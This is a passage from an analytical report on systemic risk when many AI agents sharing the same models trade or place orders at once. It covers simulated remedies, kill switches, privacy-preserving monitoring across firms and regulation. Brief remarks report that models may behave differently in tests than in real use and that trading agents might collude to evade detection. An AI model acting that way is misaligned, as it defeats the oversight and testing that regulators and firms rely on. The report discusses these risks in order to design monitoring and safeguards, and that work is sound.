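A large seller can also spread its order over several days, which gives new buyers time to arrive. In a simplified formula by Kohli, the effect of a sale on the price fades by 5 percent a day. Selling over five days instead of one then lowers the peak effect by about 10 percent, and selling over ten days by about 20 percent. The reductions are modest, but a smaller fall in price may also trigger fewer automatic rules at other funds.

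### Kohli's test of remedies

Kohli tested these measures in his simulated market of wealth-management agents. In the standard version, agents held 5 percent of the market and about 80 percent of them used one model provider. He compared markets with and without each remedy, keeping the clients, news and share returns the same. He again measured tail loss (which he calls "tail liquidation"), the fall that agents' own trading causes in the worst five-day periods.

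| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Clients spread equally over ten model providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personalized advice | +6% |
| Strong random variation added to agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% |
| Participation limit | −35% |
| Varied risk thresholds | −52% |
| Varied thresholds, five-day trades and participation limit together | −63% |

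When agents' combined orders passed 20 percent of normal daily volume, the participation limit capped them at 10 percent. By itself, the limit restricted trading on about 15 percent of days, but with the other two measures in place it was needed on only 0.7 percent. The three measures together had no measurable cost for clients, and they cut tail losses by 59 to 70 percent under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

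Randomizing the agents' risk rules helped, but randomizing their opinions did not. Agents with randomly changing opinions traded far more often, which cost clients up to 2.3 percent a year and made tail losses worse.

The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. For agents that reduced their holdings when the market became volatile, varying the thresholds cut tail losses by 65 percent, while slower trading cut them by 19 percent. For agents that sold after their client had lost a set amount, slower trading cut tail losses by 34 percent. Varying the thresholds cut them by only 8 percent, which could be chance. These clients already held different proportions of shares, so they reached their loss limits at different times.

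Spreading clients over more providers limited the damage when only one provider's agents received false information. Prices fell less when that provider had a smaller share of agents, and they fell 0.67 percent when its share was 40 percent. When the false information reached every provider, spreading clients made almost no difference, but the three measures combined reduced the price drop from 1.22 to 0.64 percent.

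Some of the benefit of slow trading may come from Kohli's use of a five-day window to measure falls, because when a sale takes ten days, part of the fall lies outside any such window. But he also replayed seven real market declines with simulated agents added and recorded the largest fall the agents caused at any point. The combined measures reduced that fall by 62 percent on average, so the benefit doesn't depend on the five-day window.

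A more serious limitation is that the other investors in the simulation follow a fixed formula. Real traders who knew that agents would be selling for the next five days could sell before them, which would make the fall happen sooner.

### Who could stop agents that share no exchange?

An exchange can halt trading for everyone who uses it, but no single organization can stop all the agents that order parts from different suppliers or trade through different brokers.

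The deployer has the most direct control. It can cancel its agent's unfilled orders, withdraw the agent's access to the firm's accounts and put a person in charge. But it sees only its own agent, and stopping alone may put its firm at a disadvantage. If forty manufacturers are ordering during a shortage, one that pauses its purchasing agent loses its place in the queue while the others keep ordering. Calling all forty firms also takes time, and some may have nobody on duty at night.

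A platform such as a broker, an online marketplace or a large supplier can see the combined effect of its customers' orders, and can refuse or delay all of them at once. Robinhood's customers open separate accounts for their agents, so the company could presumably pause those accounts while people continue to trade for themselves. A platform that can't identify agents would have to stop everyone's orders. Agents could also move to a rival platform, and they may rush to trade before a pause if they can predict it.

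The model provider can reach agents in many markets at once, so it is the natural party to act when the model itself is at fault, for example by withdrawing an update that has made thousands of agents sell. It is badly placed to judge other emergencies, because it doesn't see the agents' combined orders or how much a market can absorb. It may also be unable to tell trading agents from others, so cutting off a model could stop software that books medical appointments. The provider can't stop copies of a freely downloadable model running on a firm's own computers. If many deployers have chosen the same backup model, a shutdown would move their agents from one shared model to another.

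None of these parties can stop every agent in a market. The Bank of England is considering guardrails that might do so, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

### What a sudden stop would break

Stopping agents removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose agents are trying to sell 10,000 shares and buy 12,000, while everyone else is trying to sell 5,000 and buy 1,000. Sell orders exceed buy orders by 2,000 shares. If the exchange stops the agents, that imbalance doubles to 4,000 shares, even though the agents accounted for two thirds of the selling.

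A stop can also leave trades half finished. If an agent is stopped after buying shares but before selling futures to protect against a fall, its owner carries a risk that nobody chose. Orders the agent has left waiting in the market can also execute after it has lost the ability to cancel them. A stop should therefore cancel waiting orders or leave the agent able to do so. Clients who rely on an agent to limit their losses would need another way to sell during a stop.

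Restarting can set off a new rush. The 200 purchasing agents that normally place 20 orders an hour between them would have about 80 orders waiting after a four-hour stop. If all the agents resume at once, the supplier receives four hours' orders within minutes, and a monitor may flag the backlog as another cascade. The supplier could let the agents resume at random times over the next few hours, after each has discarded its old decisions and read the current delivery time.

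Purchasing agents may not need to stop completely. Each of the forty manufacturers uses 1,000 units a week, so the supplier could keep accepting orders up to that amount from each one and hold the rest for a day. Production would continue at firms with normal stocks, and a manufacturer about to run out could ask a person at the supplier to release its extra order.

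## What monitoring across firms would require

The supplier can hold back the forty manufacturers' extra orders because it receives all of them. When orders are split among several suppliers or brokers, no one sees them all. A deployer sees only its own agents, and a model provider sees requests from many deployers but not the orders that follow. A regulator can inspect orders in the market it supervises but usually doesn't know which model produced them.

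Suppose a model update makes agents more cautious overnight. Investors' agents sell shares, and purchasing agents cut their orders for copper. The securities regulator sees fairly heavy trading that morning, while copper dealers see that orders are down. The model's provider knows about the update but may never connect it with either change.

### Three ways to combine what firms know

The most direct remedy is a central record like the US Consolidated Audit Trail, with added fields for each agent's model and data feeds. An analyst could use it to look for clusters, identify which agents moved first, and check whether agents without a particular news feed also acted. But the existing audit trail is costly, leaves out futures, and is too slow to catch a cascade in progress. A record for agents could be much smaller and faster, but it would contain firms' strategies as well as their orders,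 making it even more attractive to hackers.

Model providers could also do the monitoring. They already scan traffic for misuse, so an extra check might cost them little. After a headline, a provider could compare the number of agents deciding to sell with the number in an ordinary hour, before the orders reached the market, because the model has to decide first. For consumer chatbots, one company's traffic might be nearly enough, since one provider has about 80 percent of worldwide use. In business software, three providers share 88 percent of spending, according to figures that Kohli cites. A monitor would need data from all three, and they would have to count the same things in the same way.

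When a thousand agents decide to sell, a model provider can't tell whether they control $1 million or $10 billion. It also can't see stop-loss rules, or downloaded models that run on other firms' computers. Some business customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep their prompts. There is also a risk of insider abuse, because an employee who noticed that thousands of agents were about to sell could profit by selling first.

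Under the third arrangement, firms jointly calculate a few statistics without handing their records to anyone.

| | Central record | Model provider | Joint statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect | Clusters, leaders and, with the right fields, shared models | Agents on its own model making the same decision | Average correlation and the size of combined orders |
| Misses | Activity in other markets | Other providers' agents, and what happens after the decision | Which agents acted together, and why |
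| Cost | High | Probably low | Little computing, but firms must agree on what to count |
| Exposes | Every firm's orders | Customers' plans, to the provider | Only totals, if enough firms take part |

### Calculating correlation from hidden numbers

Kohli proposes the joint method for wealth-management platforms, but it would work equally well for the 200 purchasing agents. Each firm first converts its agent's activity into a standard score by subtracting the agent's normal average and dividing by its standard deviation. An agent that orders in one hour out of ten has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An hour with an order therefore scores (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3, and an hour without one scores −0.33. Firms should use the normal average for each time of day, or their agents will seem correlated just because the firms share working hours.

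The firms then add up their scores by secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals a sum across firms without revealing any firm's contribution. In a simple version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number. One firm adds it to its score and the other subtracts it. Here is how three firms with scores of 3, −1 and 2 might do this:

| Firm | Score | Number shared by A and B | Number shared by A and C | Number shared by B and C | What the firm sends |
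|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +47 | +12 | | 62 |
| B | −1 | −47 | | +85 | 37 |
| C | 2 | | −12 | −85 | −95 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the monitor gets the correct total of 4. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a wide range that nobody can infer a firm's score from what it sends. If firm B's connection fails, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so real systems let the remaining firms reconstruct them.

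The monitor now has one number for the hour, the total S. Each score has a variance of 1, so by the formula for the variance of a total, the long-run average of S², written E[S²], is N + N(N − 1)ρ. The correlation is therefore:

ρ = (E[S²] − N) / (N(N − 1))

If the 200 agents are independent, S², the square of their summed scores, averages 200. If it averages 2,190 instead, ρ, the average correlation between pairs of agents, is 1,990/39,800, or 0.05. The monitor can then calculate the effective number of independent agents, about 18, without any firm disclosing an order. A platform with many clients can add up their scores and submit the subtotal.

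The idea of monitoring across firms predates language-model agents. In 2012, Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that banks and funds use cryptography to share sums, variances, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party. They illustrated the proposal with the real-estate loans of three large US banks.

Their scheme is best suited to firms' holdings, while Kohli's measures agents' trades. Holdings could give an earlier warning, because funds crowd into the same shares before anybody sells. In July 2007, the funds might have noticed the crowding if they had added up their combined exposure to cheap shares, but they would have needed to know that cheap shares were the right thing to count.

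### The price of privacy noise

Exact totals can leak information when firms publish them repeatedly. If a bank leaves the group and the other banks' loans barely change, the fall in the total is roughly the size of that bank's loans. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, so the published results look almost the same with or without any one client's data. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger protection. At an ε of 0.5, one client's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.65, with a tiny allowance for exceptions.

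The monitor can subtract the noise's known variance from the average of S². The noise still adds some uncertainty, but this shrinks as the population grows, because the correlated part of S grows in proportion to the number of agents while the noise needed to hide one client stays the same.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 50 and the agents' correlation is 0.05. By Kohli's formula, the noise raises the typical error in the effective number from 20 percent to 43 percent with 200 agents and 50 hours of data, but makes no noticeable difference with 20,000 agents. Kohli also tested the noise on five years of simulated daily totals. At an ε of 0.5, the median error was 0.2 percent with 100,000 clients and 0.002 percent with 10 million.

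Noise causes more trouble when a monitor uses the totals to decide whether to restrict trading that day, because the decision depends on a single day's total, whereas a correlation estimate averages the noise over many days. Kohli also ran his participation limit on noisy totals. With exact totals, the limit cut tail losses by 41 percent in these runs.

| Clients | ε | Cut in tail loss | Extra days with the limit on |
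|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 24% | 23.4 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 4 | 39% | 2.6 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 42% | None |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 41% | None |

Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts are near the bottom of this range, so a limit based on them alone would need weaker privacy protections or would often restrict trading for no reason.

The noise in Kohli's scheme hides individual clients but is much smaller than a large platform's subtotal. If all the other platforms shared their subtotals with the monitor, the monitor could subtract them from the total and learn the large platform's subtotal almost exactly. Kohli assumes that firms run the cryptography correctly and does not examine this kind of collusion in detail.

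### What a total can't show

If 100 agents always buy when the other 100 sell, their scores cancel, S is always zero, and the formula gives a correlation of −0.005. The monitor would classify the agents as independent, even though they form two groups that each act in lockstep. Separate totals for buying and selling would reveal the pattern.

A total across firms doesn't show what caused a moderate correlation, or whether it is spread across the whole group or comes from a small cluster. The firms could calculate separate totals for each model, news feed or product, but each extra split leaves fewer firms in a group. If only two firms are left, each can work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. Separate totals for each stock would still be useful, because agents with similar views can crowd into the same stocks.

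Standard scores also ignore size, so the firms should submit a second number, the money value of their net orders. If they agreed to share only one number, it should probably be this one, because it predicted severe selling better in Kohli's simulations.

#### False reports

Secrecy makes false submissions hard to notice. If the 200 agents are independent, one firm can submit random numbers with a typical size of 45 and raise the measured correlation from zero to about 0.05. The firm might do this to trigger a needless pause, or because its software is faulty. Hiding synchronized behavior requires a larger participant. If the true correlation is 0.05 and a platform with half the agents submits only zeros, the measured correlation falls to 0.01.

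Cryptography can limit how much a false number distorts the result. A firm can prove that its hidden number lies within an allowed range without revealing it. If each agent's score must be between −3 and 3, a firm with one agent could hardly change the result. But a platform with 100 agents could still submit anything from −300 to 300, and a number within the range may still be false. The monitor would therefore need to check some firms' numbers against their original records afterward. Each firm would have to deposit a sealed copy of its number when it submits, so that it couldn't later claim to have sent a different one.

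### Competition law, secrecy and borders

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, because knowing a competitor's current prices or planned orders makes collusion easier. For decades, the US antitrust agencies described conditions under which they would normally not challenge surveys of healthcare providers, and firms in other industries relied on them too. An outside party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Even before then, a monitor that has to catch a rush within minutes would not have met the conditions, because it needs data much less than three months old.

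Secure aggregation hides each firm's data, but the totals can still reveal what competitors are doing. Suppose three petrol stations receive the average of their price changes every hour. A station that has just raised its price can work out whether the other two have followed, which it needs to know to keep prices high. A monitor that sent live totals back to sellers could therefore encourage the collusion it was supposed to detect. Sending totals only to a public authority, under a law that requires firms to report, would be safer because the firms would exchange no data with one another.

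Such a law would also help with confidentiality. Firms promise their clients secrecy, and they guard their own strategies. Totals reveal little about clients or strategies, but inspectors who check for false reports need the original records. They would need a legal right to demand those records and a duty to keep them secret.

Monitoring is harder across borders, since the provider may be in California, the deployer in London and the exchange in Chicago. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 countries that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. The board coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions aren't legally binding. Securities regulators share records on request, but mostly to investigate suspected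 misconduct, and there may be none when agents rush to sell because they share a model.

Authorities in different countries could share totals more easily than client records. Two authorities could each collect a total from the firms they supervise and add the two together, provided they defined an agent and a standard score in the same way.

### Why firms might stay out

Suppose a joint monitor costs each of the forty manufacturers $20,000 a year and prevents a rush that would otherwise cost each of them $100,000 every other year. Each firm avoids an average loss of $50,000 a year, so joining seems worthwhile. But the monitor works almost as well with thirty-nine firms, so a firm that stays out gets nearly the same protection and saves the $20,000. If enough firms reason this way, the monitor fails.

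Firms may also be reluctant to take part because a high correlation could prompt awkward questions about their choice of model or later serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Voluntary monitoring would probably attract mostly careful firms and those with nothing to hide, so its results would make the whole population look safer than it is. A broker or marketplace could require reports from its own customers, but only a legal requirement could compel reporting across all brokers and marketplaces.

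### When the warning becomes the common cause

A warning that reaches every agent is a shared signal. Suppose the feedback gain is 0.8 and the monitor announces a high risk of a cascade. If the announcement makes agents sell enough to lower prices by 1 percent, their reactions to one another will increase the fall to 5 percent. The warning will seem correct, even if no cascade would have occurred without it.

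The monitor could warn only the body with the power to slow trading, and publish its figures weeks later. That limits the rush to trade on a warning, but it creates inside information, and firms that aren't told can't prepare. The monitor could instead contact a few of the largest deployers privately. The Bank of England already does something similar. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise concerns with the firms involved before speaking to regulators, according to the Commons.

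This order makes sense when one firm has a faulty algorithm. It works less well when the problem is that hundreds of firms' agents happen to act alike, because each firm can truthfully reply that its own agent is behaving correctly. The Bank would also have to avoid giving every firm the same advice, since telling them all to cut their risk by a tenth that afternoon would cause the selling it wanted to prevent. It could give firms different dates, or ask them only to stop adding to their positions.

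### What officials had decided by late 2026

In her June speech, Breeden said that current regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. She raised several possible remedies, including a market-wide kill switch and adding public policy goals to agents' objectives, but did not commit the Bank of England to any of them.

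A goal such as protecting market stability would be hard to build into an agent, because each agent sees only its own small order, which looks harmless. If every developer solved this with the same rule, such as not selling after a 5 percent fall, agents would have a strong reason to sell just before prices fell that far.

In a 2024 speech at the University of Exeter, Hall said that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would answer for the consequences, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. His November 2026 warning, as Jakubowski summarizes it, adds a threat to the supply of liquidity. Holding heads of trading responsible gives them a good incentive to control their own firm's agents, but they can't see other firms' agents.

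The Bank of England's November assessment says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority. It also pointed out that a cascade could occur outside trading. If customers' agents all move deposits out of a bank at the first bad news, the bank and its regulators have less time to respond.

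The committee had new data from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 80 percent of firms answering the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These percentages count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control or how many of the agents use the same model.

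International work has concentrated on individual institutions. In June, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed twelve practices on matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The final version came out in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the board did not intend the June draft as an international standard or develop the practices for frontier models. The draft encourages supervisors and institutions to share information, including across borders, which could be a starting point for joint statistics.

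#### The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty that covers many deployers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines partly by a model's reach in the EU market. A provider might therefore have to consider what happens when thousands of deployers run its model. But this duty applies to each provider separately. The Act doesn't require providers to combine their traffic data or deployers to report their agents' orders. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

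Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable and test agents before and after deployment. An organization that followed this advice would have better records to contribute to a joint monitor. But the framework doesn't give any authority the power to collect those records from several firms, so it doesn't cover synchronized behavior between competitors.

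### The case for relying on existing market rules

One can reasonably argue that financial markets need no new monitor. Circuit breakers and order limits apply to every order, whatever software sent it. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* noted that firms' own risk management and the regulation of individual firms can help control the AI, including agents, that banks and insurers use in core decisions. New reporting systems can also cost several times what their designers expect, as the US audit trail did.

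The financial industry generally prefers rules that don't single out AI. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its approach technology-neutral and principles-based, and welcomed the Board's recognition that not adopting AI can also be risky. This preference isn't surprising, since GFMA's members would bear much of the cost of new rules. But technology neutrality has some merit, because a rule written only for AI agents would have missed the forced selling of August 2007, which did harm without any language models.

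The need may also not be urgent in professional markets. In November 2026, traders still considered agents that trade on their own "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). The traders have a stake in this forecast because it concerns their own jobs, but it fits the survey finding that only 2 percent of firms had agents with broad autonomy.

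Existing rules work less well once agents become common. Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with simulated agents holding 10 percent of the market and a 7 percent market-wide halt in place. The agents still deepened the 39.7 percent fall by 8.6 percentage points. The result was different in the replays of 2008 and 2022, where the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final low was no deeper. Even so, the 2020 result suggests that a halt doesn't make up for synchronized selling in a fast crash.

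Relying on existing rules is defensible while agents control little money, but someone has to track how much they control. Hall told Parliament that the Bank's job was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected. Occasional surveys of firms would be slow to detect a change. A monthly total of agents' net orders, collected from the largest brokers by secure aggregation, would be more informative and would require no new powers to stop trading. The argument for relying on existing rules hardly applies outside finance, because buyers of electronic components, for example, have no circuit breakers.

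### Testing populations as well as models

People who oversee AI alignment usually check one model at a time to see whether it does what its developers and users intend. The forty purchasing agents would pass such a check, and so would wealth-management agents that give sensible advice but all trade on it at once. In Kohli's simulations, agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately produced about 1.5 to 1.9 times the tail losses of a conventional automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates. Both had the same views, so testing their advice would not have distinguished them.

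Oversight also needs tests in which many agents act in the same market. The Bank of England could adapt its system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how the financial sector would respond to a hypothetical shock. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms told the Bank how they would respond to a sudden market shock. The Bank then worked out the combined effect and asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not plan to make, which neither side could have discovered alone.

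The second exercise covers private markets and should end in 2027. It includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is a different risk from agents acting in unison. The next exercise may cover turmoil caused by AI, but the Bank of England had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

An exercise for agents could test the software itself instead of asking managers what they would do. Each firm would run its own agent, with its real prompt, tools and risk rules, on the same invented news. The Bank would add up the orders, calculate the new prices and send them back for another round. Suppose the agents sell £2 billion of shares in response to the news, and another £1.2 billion in response to the resulting price fall. The feedback gain is then about 0.6, and if it stayed there, total sales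 would reach £5 billion. The exercise would let firms test their agents together without revealing their prompts to competitors, which they can't do by themselves.

The test might not include foreign firms or retail customers' agents, and a model update could make its results outdated within weeks. Breeden also points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Agents that recognized the exercise might trade more cautiously than in a real crash. Firms could reduce this risk by sending the invented news through the agents' normal feeds, in a sealed copy of their usual software.

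A test result or an alarm is useful only if some organization is responsible for responding to it. That organization would need the power to demand totals from firms, check them against original records and order a slowdown. It would also need staff on duty whenever agents trade, and legal protection for reasonable mistakes, since most of its alarms would be false. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority could divide this work for financial markets, and a competition authority would be the natural choice for pricing agents. No existing regulator has a similar role for factories' purchasing agents, so large distributors would probably have to do the work themselves, using their own order books.
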